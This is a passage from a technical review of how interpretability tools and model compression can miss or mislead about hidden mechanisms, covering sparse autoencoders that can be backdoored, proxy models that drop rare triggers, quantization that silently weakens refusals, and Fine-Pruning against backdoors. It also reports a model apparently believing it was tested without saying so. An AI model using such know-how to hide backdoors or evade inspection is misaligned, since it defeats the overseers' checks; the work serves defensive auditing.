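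This kind of attack reduces accuracy less in wider networks. When Bareeva and colleagues altered 16 small classifiers, the narrowest lost between 30 and 51 points of accuracy and the widest lost between 2 and 5. Wider networks apparently have more room for a false picture alongside their normal behaviour. In a wide network, fine-tuning therefore leaves only changed weights and a slight loss of accuracy, as almost any inexact rewrite does.

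### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Inspectors of language models mostly use newer tools. Recent studies have changed the inputs to these tools, applied the tools to fine-tuned models, or tampered with the tools themselves. Few studies have tested rewrites designed to mislead these tools while preserving a language model's behaviour, so the evidence about such rewrites is indirect.

A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any input, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. A program usually labels each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it. These labels have the same limitation as top images, because they describe the feature only on the texts collected.

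Even when a model's weights stay fixed, the features reported for a text can change when its meaning does not. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, paraphrased sentences and compared the 20 strongest features before and after, using sparse autoencoders and similar tools on five small language models. Depending on the model and tool, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 remained when they replaced one word with a synonym, and roughly 5 to 14 remained when a language model rephrased the whole sentence. In one example, features about cultivating a pathogen gave way to features about workplace culture. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since even the single-word changes altered the predicted next word 21% of the time. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also left the weights unchanged,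 but searched deliberately for inputs that change the reported features and found them across several models and datasets.

A sparse autoencoder can score well on quality measures and still give a false reading of a network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders often score about as well on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, as on a trained one.

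Someone can also alter the inspection tool itself. Some users insert a sparse autoencoder into a running model, so that later layers receive the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) changed only the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds activations. An inspector would see the same features as before for any given activation, but the model now added a harmless, unrequested line to the code it wrote. In another version, it did so only when the prompt contained a cue. Several standard quality measures changed little. The language model's weights did not change, so comparing them with the original's would not reveal the alteration.

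Inspectors sometimes apply the original model's autoencoder to an altered copy to see what changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this with a small Gemma model and treats any change in the features as a genuine change in the model's representations. That reasoning would fail after an exact rotation of the residual stream, unless the inspector undid the rotation first.

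Attribution graphs show which features influenced which others on the way to an output. Researchers usually trace them in a modified model that replaces hard-to-interpret parts with sparse, readable components, so errors in those components can become errors in the graph. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changes a fact in a model and uses attribution graphs to locate the features involved. It reports that the tool used to read the model becomes less accurate after the edit because the tool is not updated, and warns that a wrong location can still look convincing.

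### Descriptions of activations in text

Two newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested such oracles on, among other things, models trained to hide a secret word. A natural language autoencoder consists of a writer, which describes an activation h in text, and a reader, which tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training maximizes

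cos(reader(writer(h)), h)

which equals 1 when the rebuilt activation points in exactly the same direction as h.

This formula does not require the text to be true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines how much a high score can establish about any single claim in a description. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while explaining it wrongly. For example, if the writer described every refusal as a soup recipe, the reader could learn the code and rebuild the activations perfectly.

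Even so, these tools can find things in altered models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 copies of four base models, with each copy fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Writers trained on the base models stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. Copies with different secret words received the same text and produced different answers, so the writers can't have been only guessing the surrounding text. Such guessing is a common worry about these tools, which Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) also raise in *Building Better Activation Oracles*.

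Other results show false alarms and misses:

- *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described how fine-tuned models' activations differ from the originals'. For one model, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of copies that had nothing to do with books.
- *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots, in which an activation contains a concept but the oracle does not name it.
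- *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily tools can read a planted behaviour depends strongly on how researchers trained it into the model.
- Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that longer training can make these autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks.

The secret-word models were trained to keep a word out of their answers, but not to hide it from an activation reader. Finding the word is therefore an easier test than finding a deliberately disguised mechanism.

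### Checks an inspector can run

Most of these checks are much more informative when the inspector can also run them on the original network, because a network without misleading units may give odd results too. The table covers image classifiers.

| Check | What a failed check looks like | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two networks' diagrams | Extra units, or a path from the input straight to a late layer | Fine-tuning of existing weights |
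| Give the rewritten network's pictures to the original | The matching unit in the original barely responds | Problems already in the original |
| Delete units that are silent on real data, in a copy | Answers on photographs stay the same, but other units' pictures change | Attacks that use active units |
| Compare each unit's picture with its top images | The picture shows a penguin and the photographs show rifles | Attacks that change both |
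| Keep only a unit's most important connections and redraw its picture | The subject of the picture changes | Attacks that also change which connections look important |

Comparing a unit's picture with its top images exposes the attack by Bareeva and colleagues, because that attack tries to preserve activations on photographs. About 91 of the rifle feature's top 100 images were the same before and after the rewrite, and none showed a penguin. Bareeva and colleagues also altered a ResNet-50 unit that detects wolf spiders so that its picture showed a Dalmatian. About 72 of that unit's top 100 images stayed the same, although the top image was a Dalmatian.

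The last check in the table comes from the 2024 work by Nanfack and colleagues. When they kept only the 30% of connections that mattered most to one altered AlexNet unit, its original picture largely returned. They then designed another attack that also changes which connections appear important. It worked on one unit's connections at a time, but worked less well when they attacked several units together while trying to preserve the network's accuracy.

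An inspector could also stop the visualization program before the unit's activation exceeds the highest level that photographs produce, which should keep silent units switched off. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this but expect an attacker could adapt to it. Changing the program's other settings is less promising. When they turned off the program's usual random shifts and rotations, the fooling circuit's classifier remained just as accurate. When the program started from a photograph instead of noise, silent units still produced false pictures.

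The inspector should compare a running model's outputs with and without the sparse autoencoder inserted into it. A large change in behaviour, especially one that appears only with certain prompts, is a reason to reject the autoencoder even if its quality scores are high. The inspector can also train a second autoencoder on a randomly initialized copy of the model. If the two autoencoders score about the same, the score is not evidence that the features are real.

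If a tool's text description contains a suspicious word, the inspector should check for a false alarm by measuring how often the same word appears in descriptions of the original model and of unrelated models. Asking the same question repeatedly also helps. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested four oracles on models with secret words. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 answers was the best guide to correctness, while the oracle's rating of its own confidence gave no useful signal. If the inspector can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one is more accurate. Widely scattered answers count as a failed check, but close agreement is weaker evidence, because a rewrite might cause an oracle to give the same wrong answer every time.

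## Judging a simplified copy made for interpretation

Interpretability tools can mislead an inspector even when nobody has tampered with the network or manipulated a visualization. Many of these tools analyze a simplified copy of the network, called a proxy model. Nobody deploys the proxy, so its lower accuracy does no direct harm, but an inspector who finds no hidden mechanism in it may wrongly conclude that the original has none.

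### An experiment with nested brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how well such copies predict the original model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on strings of brackets such as ([]{}), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The test was to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back.

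Each transformer had two layers, with one attention head per layer. An attention head draws information from earlier positions in the text. It computes two lists of numbers for every position, a query and a key, and the dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information the first position draws from the second. In the trained networks, the first layer appeared to compute each bracket's nesting depth, and the second layer used that depth to find the bracket that needs closing.

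Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the direction along which a set of vectors is largest overall, then the largest direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They fitted it to the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and kept only the first few of 32 directions.
- Clustering sorts the queries and keys from such a sample into groups. The copy replaces each query or key with the centre of the nearest group.
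- One-hot attention makes the head draw only from the position with the highest score. It needs no data.

They then compared each copy with the original on sets of 20,000 new strings.

| Copy | Familiar arrangements of brackets | New arrangements | Deeper nesting than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, four directions | Nearly 100% the same predictions | Much less agreement | Less agreement |
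| Clustering | Close agreement | Less agreement | Less agreement |
| One-hot attention | Close agreement | Close agreement | Copy slightly more accurate than the original |

The strings in the first test had arrangements of opening and closing brackets that also occurred in training, but with different bracket types. A copy using four of the head's 32 directions passed this test but made errors on new arrangements, where the original was almost perfect. An inspector who took the pass as evidence that the head is simple, and relied on the copy, would have wrongly predicted that the original would fail on new arrangements. The strings with familiar arrangements were also much shorter than most of the others, so Friedman and colleagues tested short strings with new arrangements separately. The copies made errors on those too.

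### What the copies got wrong

The largest directions encoded coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. On new arrangements, the simplified heads often attended to a bracket an even number of positions from the right one. At familiar depths, a copy with eight directions made mistakes similar to the original's, as both tended to attend to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow. But at depths 11 and 12, the original often succeeded where the copy failed. A copy can therefore account for the mistakes an inspector already knows about and still mispredict the network on other inputs.

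One-hot attention erred in the other direction. Suppose the correct bracket, "(", receives 40% of the attention and two "[" brackets receive 30% each. The original gives "[" 60% in total, so it may wrongly answer "]". The one-hot copy attends only to "(" and answers correctly. Something like this happened at unfamiliar depths, where the copy did better mainly when the original's highest score was already on the correct bracket. This error is more dangerous for a safety inspector, because the copy behaves well on inputs where the original fails.

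### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD experiment on larger transformers, with four layers of four heads, trained to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the copy agreed with the original on characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It did not drop on Java functions that were more deeply nested than those in training, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

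The difference between languages was larger when the network had to retrieve something exact, such as a closing bracket or a name used earlier, than when it predicted spaces or Java keywords. In the worst case, reducing one head from 64 directions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language. That head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

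The models are small, and each copy simplified only one part of the model. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger discrepancies.

### Why a fitted copy can omit a rare mechanism

With all 32 directions u₁ to u₃₂, the dot product of a query q and a key k is

q·k = (q·u₁)(k·u₁) + (q·u₂)(k·u₂) + … + (q·u₃₂)(k·u₃₂)

The four-direction copy keeps the first four terms. If the other 28 are close to zero on the strings used for fitting, dropping them makes almost no difference there, but they may be large on other strings. Based on plots of the queries and keys, Friedman and colleagues suggested that the network might use extra directions for depths beyond 10, and that SVD had dropped these because the fitting data contained no such depths.

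A rare trigger could have the same effect. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which are (10, 0) or (−10, 0) on ordinary text and (0, 10) when the trigger is present. A later unit, max(0, h₂ − 5), starts the planted behaviour. SVD fitted to ordinary text finds only the first direction, so the copy sets h₂ to zero on every input. The unit can't activate in the copy even if the inspector types the trigger, so testing the copy more thoroughly would not reveal the planted behaviour.

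Including the trigger in the fitting data may not be enough. With 999 ordinary texts and one triggered text, the squared lengths add up to 99,900 along the first direction and 100 along the second. An inspector who keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the total would still drop the second, which accounts for only 0.1%. Friedman and colleagues similarly say of their own results that more varied data might close some of the gaps, but that a feature can be important for generalization and still account for little of the variation.

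They planted no backdoors, so applying their result to triggers is an inference. It applies most directly to copies whose directions are fixed in advance from a sample of data.

### The proxy fidelity problem

Perfect agreement on outputs would not settle the matter either. Both of these small networks compute the absolute value of x:

max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

2·max(0, x) − x

The original network has a unit that activates on negative inputs, but the simplified copy does not, because it passes x directly to the output. An inspector who studied only the copy could correctly report that none of its units responds to negative inputs, but would be wrong to conclude the same about the original.

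*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety published in November 2026, uses the term "proxy fidelity problem" for the possibility that a simplified copy, or proxy, and the original network may each contain circuits that the other lacks. If researchers find no "deception circuit" in the proxy, they cannot conclude that the original has none, or even that the proxy has none. The survey treats it as an open question what evidence would justify a claim about the original.

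One possible test is an interchange intervention. Suppose a proxy indicates that a certain activation in the original network encodes nesting depth. A researcher runs the original on two strings, copies that activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the original now outputs a bracket as if the depth had changed. Success links a mechanism in the proxy to one in the original, but the original may still have other mechanisms that the proxy lacks. A theorem would address that gap if it limited how much the two computations could differ, given how accurately the proxy reconstructs the original's activations. The survey lists such a theorem as future work.

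### Replacement models and their error terms

The attribution graphs mentioned in the previous section usually come from a proxy called a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built one for an 18-layer language model. They kept the model's attention layers but swapped its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of ordinary units that alternate with those layers, for a cross-layer transcoder. This separately trained network converts each MLP's input into a list of features, most of them inactive, and uses them to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones.

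With every MLP replaced, the model's top prediction matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that most results of this kind come from small models and short texts like those used to train the transcoder. Researchers have not adequately tested simplified copies on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, which are the most likely to contain a trigger.

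To study a single prompt, researchers correct the copy with an error term for each layer:

error = h − ĥ

where h is the original's MLP output on that prompt and ĥ is the transcoder's prediction. Adding the error to ĥ gives h again. Researchers also fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original's run. The corrected copy then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but it would do so with any transcoder. If ĥ were always zero, the error term would simply be h, and the features would explain nothing. An exact match is therefore not evidence of a good explanation, and an inspector should ask how much of the output depends on the error terms.

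The program *circuit-tracer* includes the errors in its graphs as separate nodes. It calculates how strongly each feature, error node and input token affects every other feature and the output. A graph shows what an error influences but not what produced it. If an error node strongly affects a suspicious answer, the inspector knows which layer to examine in the original. But each graph covers one prompt, so a mechanism that stays inactive on that prompt doesn't show up in the error terms. The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't explain a mechanism that works by redirecting attention.

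Replacement models take a lot of computation to build. A model with L layers needs L matrices to read features and L(L + 1)/2 to write them, for a total of 189 matrices with 18 layers and 1,890 with 60. Training the transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, took roughly 3,844 hours of computation on H100 processors, according to the survey. Someone judging a rewritten network might therefore reuse the original's transcoder. Larger errors would then indicate that something had changed inside, although an exact rotation could also cause them. Errors of the same size would be little evidence about untested prompts.

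### Scores that make a copy look better than it is

Researchers often report how much of a model's performance survives when they insert a reconstruction of some of its activations. The usual measure starts from the loss, a penalty for poor predictions of the next token:

loss recovered = (loss with reconstruction − loss with the part removed) / (original loss − loss with the part removed)

Suppose the original loss is 1.5, the reconstruction raises it to 2.0, and removing the part raises it to 10. The loss recovered is 8/8.5, or 94%, yet the increase from 1.5 to 2.0 can still undo a great deal of training. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders then available into a single layer usually made a language model predict about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Studying circuits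 across several layers requires several such insertions, which could make the damage worse.

Simplified copies are especially unreliable at capturing rare features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that when researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice with different random starting values, often fewer than half of its features recur. Common features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, but rare or context-specific ones vary a good deal. A feature that corresponds to a trigger might therefore appear in one copy and not in another, even if the training data for both included the trigger.

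### How much of a behaviour a circuit explains

Circuit discovery can also work on the original's own parts. Researchers look for a subset of attention heads, MLPs or connections that produces a behaviour, called a circuit. To check it, they leave the circuit active and replace all other activations with values from a reference run, usually on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information. They then calculate

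sufficiency = average score with only the circuit active / average score of the full model

A circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, according to the survey. The parts of the network outside the circuit may handle unusual cases or act as backups. The reference values replace those parts' normal response to the prompt, whereas the error terms of a replacement model restore what its features miss.

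Sufficiency, like the averages used to compare compressed models, can be close to perfect even if the circuit fails on the one prompt that contains a trigger. An inspector can reduce this problem by looking for a separate circuit for each prompt. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates a subgraph of a chosen size whose output approximates the full model's. The inspector could use such a method to check whether a suspicious prompt needs a much larger subgraph than ordinary prompts do. As with attribution graphs, this only works if the inspector has the suspicious prompt.

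### Studying the original's own units

Some researchers think that a trained copy is often unnecessary. Researchers usually build one because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few units packs unrelated concepts into the same unit, so the concepts must be separated before anyone can interpret them. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most of a network's own units are legible. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how weak activations are counted.

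If Cammarata is right, an inspector could read the original network directly and avoid the question of whether a simplified copy is faithful to it. But descriptions of units, like the labels of a sparse autoencoder's features, cover only how the units behave on the texts used to study them. A hidden mechanism could also be among the 2–4% of units that remain unexplained, which is a large number in a model of this size.

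Simplifying the network also provides some evidence for legible units. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of unit activations in one type of language model raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the weakest activations are chosen separately for each input, a unit that responds strongly to a trigger would be kept, which is an advantage over SVD with fixed directions. But the 2.9% is also an average, so the loss could rise more on rare inputs.

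### Where the aim of a complete account stands

A full description of a network's mechanisms would leave no unexplained part where something could hide. Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards that for years by breaking models into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account has proved difficult and other needs have become more urgent. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the team also has to investigate cases where models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision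 for Interpretability*.

Anthropic now builds some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one such tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they checked these findings with independent methods.

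An inspector can likewise use a simplified copy as a source of leads to test on the original. If the copy contains a suspicious mechanism, the inspector can change the corresponding activations in the original and see whether the original behaves differently. If the copy looks clean, the inspector should compare it with the original on off-distribution inputs, then fit a second copy with different data and different random starting values. The inspector should look closely at any input on which a copy and the original disagree, because the original must be using something there that the copy lacks or distorts.

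## Pruning and quantizing: what is lost and what survives

Pruned and quantized networks reach users, unlike simplified copies built for interpretation. Neither pruning nor quantizing preserves a network's function exactly. The more careful methods choose new weights that change the outputs as little as possible on a sample of ordinary inputs. They don't limit changes on other inputs, which could affect both safeguards and backdoors.

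### How pruning tools score weights

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) objected in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* that this ignores the size of the inputs. A small weight on a large input can contribute more than a large weight on a small one, and in large language models a few internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest. Their method, Wanda, runs the model on sample texts (calibration data) and scores each weight by its absolute value times the size of its input. *SparseGPT* (2023) also accounts for how the inputs vary together.

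Magnitude: Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ|

Wanda: Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

SparseGPT: Sᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to unit i. X is a table with one row for each token of calibration text and one column for each input, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares in column j. The small constant λ ensures the inverse exists. All three methods delete the weights with the lowest scores. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same unit, so every unit loses the same share of its incoming weights.

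Suppose a unit has three inputs that vary independently, and the third is active only when a trigger is present. The calibration texts don't contain the trigger.

| Input | Weight | Size on calibration texts | Magnitude score | Wanda score | SparseGPT score (λ near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ordinary feature | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Small ordinary feature | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
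| Trigger feature | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the tool must delete one weight, magnitude pruning deletes the first weight and keeps the trigger's connection, whereas Wanda and SparseGPT delete that connection. They would also delete a safeguard that depends on a feature absent from the calibration texts. In practice, ordinary texts may also activate the trigger's input. Even if they do so only weakly, the trigger's weight gets a positive score and may survive.

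SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. For example, if two inputs of size 1 have a dot product of 0.9 and both have weight 1, deleting the first weight causes a total squared error of 1 on the calibration texts. Raising the second weight to 1.9 reduces the error to 0.19, which is also the SparseGPT score of the deleted weight. But this adjustment relies on the two inputs being active together. On an unusual input that activates only the second, the unit now receives 1.9 times as much as before.

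On average, these methods work well. Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. Its mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning, 54.2% with Wanda and 54.9% with SparseGPT. The 65-billion-weight version lost less than a percentage point with either Wanda or SparseGPT. *SparseGPT* reports deleting more than 100 billion weights from models of about 175 billion, with negligible loss in their ability to predict text.

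### How quantization rounds weights

The simplest way to store a weight w in b bits is to round it to a multiple of a step size s. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, give the standard formula:

Q(w) = s · round(w / s), where s = largest |w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

With 4 bits, the largest weight is 7 steps from zero. If the weights are 0.7, 0.32 and −0.04, the step size s is 0.1 and the weights become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With 8 bits, s is about 0.0055 and they become 0.7, 0.320 and −0.039. Rounding to 4 bits sets the smallest weight to zero, just as magnitude pruning would. A single very large weight increases the step size for every weight that shares it, so most tools calculate a separate step size for each small group of weights.

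Rounding each weight to the nearest step ignores how the errors add up. The method in *GPTQ* (2022) corrects for this. As *QDA* (2026) explains, GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded, in order to minimize

‖XWᵀ − X·Q(W)ᵀ‖²

which is the total squared change in a layer's output on the calibration texts.

Suppose two inputs are always equal in those texts, both weights are 0.34, and the step is 0.1. Ordinary rounding makes both weights 0.3, so their sum drops from 0.68 to 0.6. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.38 to 0.4. The sum is then 0.7, much closer to the original. This correction makes typical outputs more accurate, but on an unusual input that activates only the second weight, the error is 0.06, larger than the 0.04 with ordinary rounding.

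### Losses that average accuracy hides

Image classifiers provided early evidence that these errors are uneven. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks for each of several kinds of compression and compared their accuracy class by class on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall average.

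| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected disproportionately |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | (baseline) |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.60% | 637 |

The test has a 5% false-positive rate, so it would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. The 16-bit result is close to that number, but the others are well above it. Among the affected classes, the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

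Hooker and colleagues also found that at 90% pruning, the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks' on 5,136 of 50,000 test images. These images were already difficult: the unpruned networks classified only about 40% of a sample of them correctly. In a study with 85 volunteers, 44% of such images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. About 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the changed answers were not clearly errors. There were also 2,019 such images for the 16-bit networks, which suggests that at mild compression most of the count reflects ordinary variation between separately trained networks.

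Pruning lowered accuracy more on off-distribution inputs. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by about 5% of its original value on clean photographs, 8% on photographs with altered brightness, and 40% on photographs with one kind of added noise.

Hooker and colleagues pruned their networks gradually during training, so the remaining weights could adapt. Pruning a finished network without further training may do more damage.

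### Safety and headline scores in language models

For language models, the same question is whether a compressed model that keeps its benchmark scores also keeps its safeguards. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares seven compression methods and gives each result as a percentage of the original model's. Its safety score covers resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), refusal of harmful requests, and the ability to answer harmless requests that sound harmful. These four rows come from the paper's two main models. AWQ, like GPTQ, is a method for storing weights in 4 bits.

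| Model and method | Knowledge kept | Reasoning kept | Safety kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda, half pruned | 84% | 40% | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ, 4 bits | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda, half pruned | 90% | 79% | 77% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AWQ, 4 bits | 99% | 95% | 93% |

GPTQ left Llama's knowledge intact but reduced its safety score by 16%, while Wanda severely damaged its reasoning but left its safety score unchanged. Across all 17 compressed models, including three made by distillation, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlations with performance were 0.36 for fairness and 0.33 for privacy, too weak to distinguish from zero with only 17 models. Truthfulness, robustness to altered inputs, and ethical judgment were more strongly correlated with performance,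 at 0.73 to 0.90.

The calibration texts partly determine which abilities survive pruning. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text with mathematics and science problems, a pruned Llama's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 36.9% to 55%. Some of the calibration problems came from the benchmark used to measure that accuracy, which may have contributed to the gain. Quantized models didn't benefit significantly. Calibration texts that include harmful requests might protect refusals from pruning in the same way, but this experiment tested only reasoning.

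*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides a more direct test, using 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Nine of the quantized versions kept their quality score within two points of the original's, or improved on it, while their refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. A tenth version narrowly missed the quality limit. In the worst case, quantizing Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ lowered its refusal rate by 68 points and raised its quality score by 8. The quality score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text, and it was probably a poor guide in this case, because rounding is unlikely to make a model that much better.

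Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, both at 4 bits. None was among 22 versions in GGUF, another common format, at 4 to 8 bits, although Kadadekar's full safety review rejected one of those. The number of bits alone therefore doesn't predict the damage.

Looking inside the models didn't help much either. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that is associated with refusing. In every quantized version that Kadadekar probed, this direction stayed almost the same as in the original (cosine similarity above 0.97), even where refusals had collapsed. Someone who checked only for this direction would have wrongly concluded that the safeguard still worked. A score based on changes in the wording of refusals flagged all ten problem versions and cleared 23 of the 45 in total, but Kadadekar tuned it on those same 45, so it needs testing on others.

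Some measured losses of refusal may have another explanation. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 300 prompts from each of several benchmarks before and after quantization. After quantization to 4 bits by simple rounding, the model complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive someone, up from 42.7%, while its ability to follow ordinary instructions hardly changed. Its compliance with more plainly harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, but with so few prompts, chance could explain that difference. Quantizing with AWQ instead lowered compliance with these requests to 11.0%.

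The smaller Qwen3-1.7B complied with 77.6% of harmful requests at 4 bits, up from 56.7%, but the share of incoherent, repetitive answers also rose, from 3% to 42%. Some of the apparent compliance was probably garbled text, so evaluators should count refusals, usable harmful answers and incoherent answers separately.

Light pruning can also weaken refusals. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports this for small models after magnitude pruning of only 10% or 20%, and attributes it to the deletion of small weights that safety training relied on. But compression need not reduce safety. *Q-realign* (2026) reports that its quantization method restores refusals damaged by fine-tuning while preserving what the model learned from the fine-tuning. A method like this changes behaviour on purpose, so the developer needs to test the result as a new model.

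### The idea behind Fine-Pruning

If compression tends to damage rarely used behaviour, it might also destroy backdoors. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested this idea on three backdoored networks that recognized faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Earlier work had found that a trigger often activates units that are idle on clean inputs, like the second unit of the toy network. Liu and colleagues therefore ran each network on clean data, ranked the units in its last convolutional layer by average activation, and deleted them, starting with the least active.

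The first deletions had no effect, because those units responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The next group responded only to triggered inputs, so deleting it reduced the attack success rate without affecting accuracy. After that, accuracy began to fall too. The backdoors failed once 68% to 82% of the layer's units had been deleted. Liu and colleagues stopped when accuracy had dropped by about 4%. By then, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

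A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they have to use accuracy alone to decide when to stop pruning. Ordinary magnitude pruning may also miss idle units, because it ranks weights by size and not by how often their units are active.

The more serious weakness is that backdoors don't have to use idle units. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can train one into the same units that process clean inputs. A ReLU unit can activate weakly on an ordinary photograph and strongly on one with the trigger, and later layers can use that difference to tell them apart. With a face-recognition backdoor of this kind, the attack success rate didn't fall until pruning had reduced accuracy to below 23%.

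Fine-Pruning adds a second step, in which the defender fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data, because pruning alone may miss a backdoor that shares units with normal behaviour. The pruning step is still needed because gradient descent changes a unit's weights only if some training input activates the unit, so fine-tuning alone may leave a backdoor intact if clean data doesn't activate its units. The table gives the attack success rates.

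| Network | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shares units | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Shares units | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Shares units | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The traffic-sign attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, which makes it harder to defeat. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 points. In the face network, fine-tuning alone removed even the ordinary backdoor, so the backdoor's units can't all have been completely idle on clean data.

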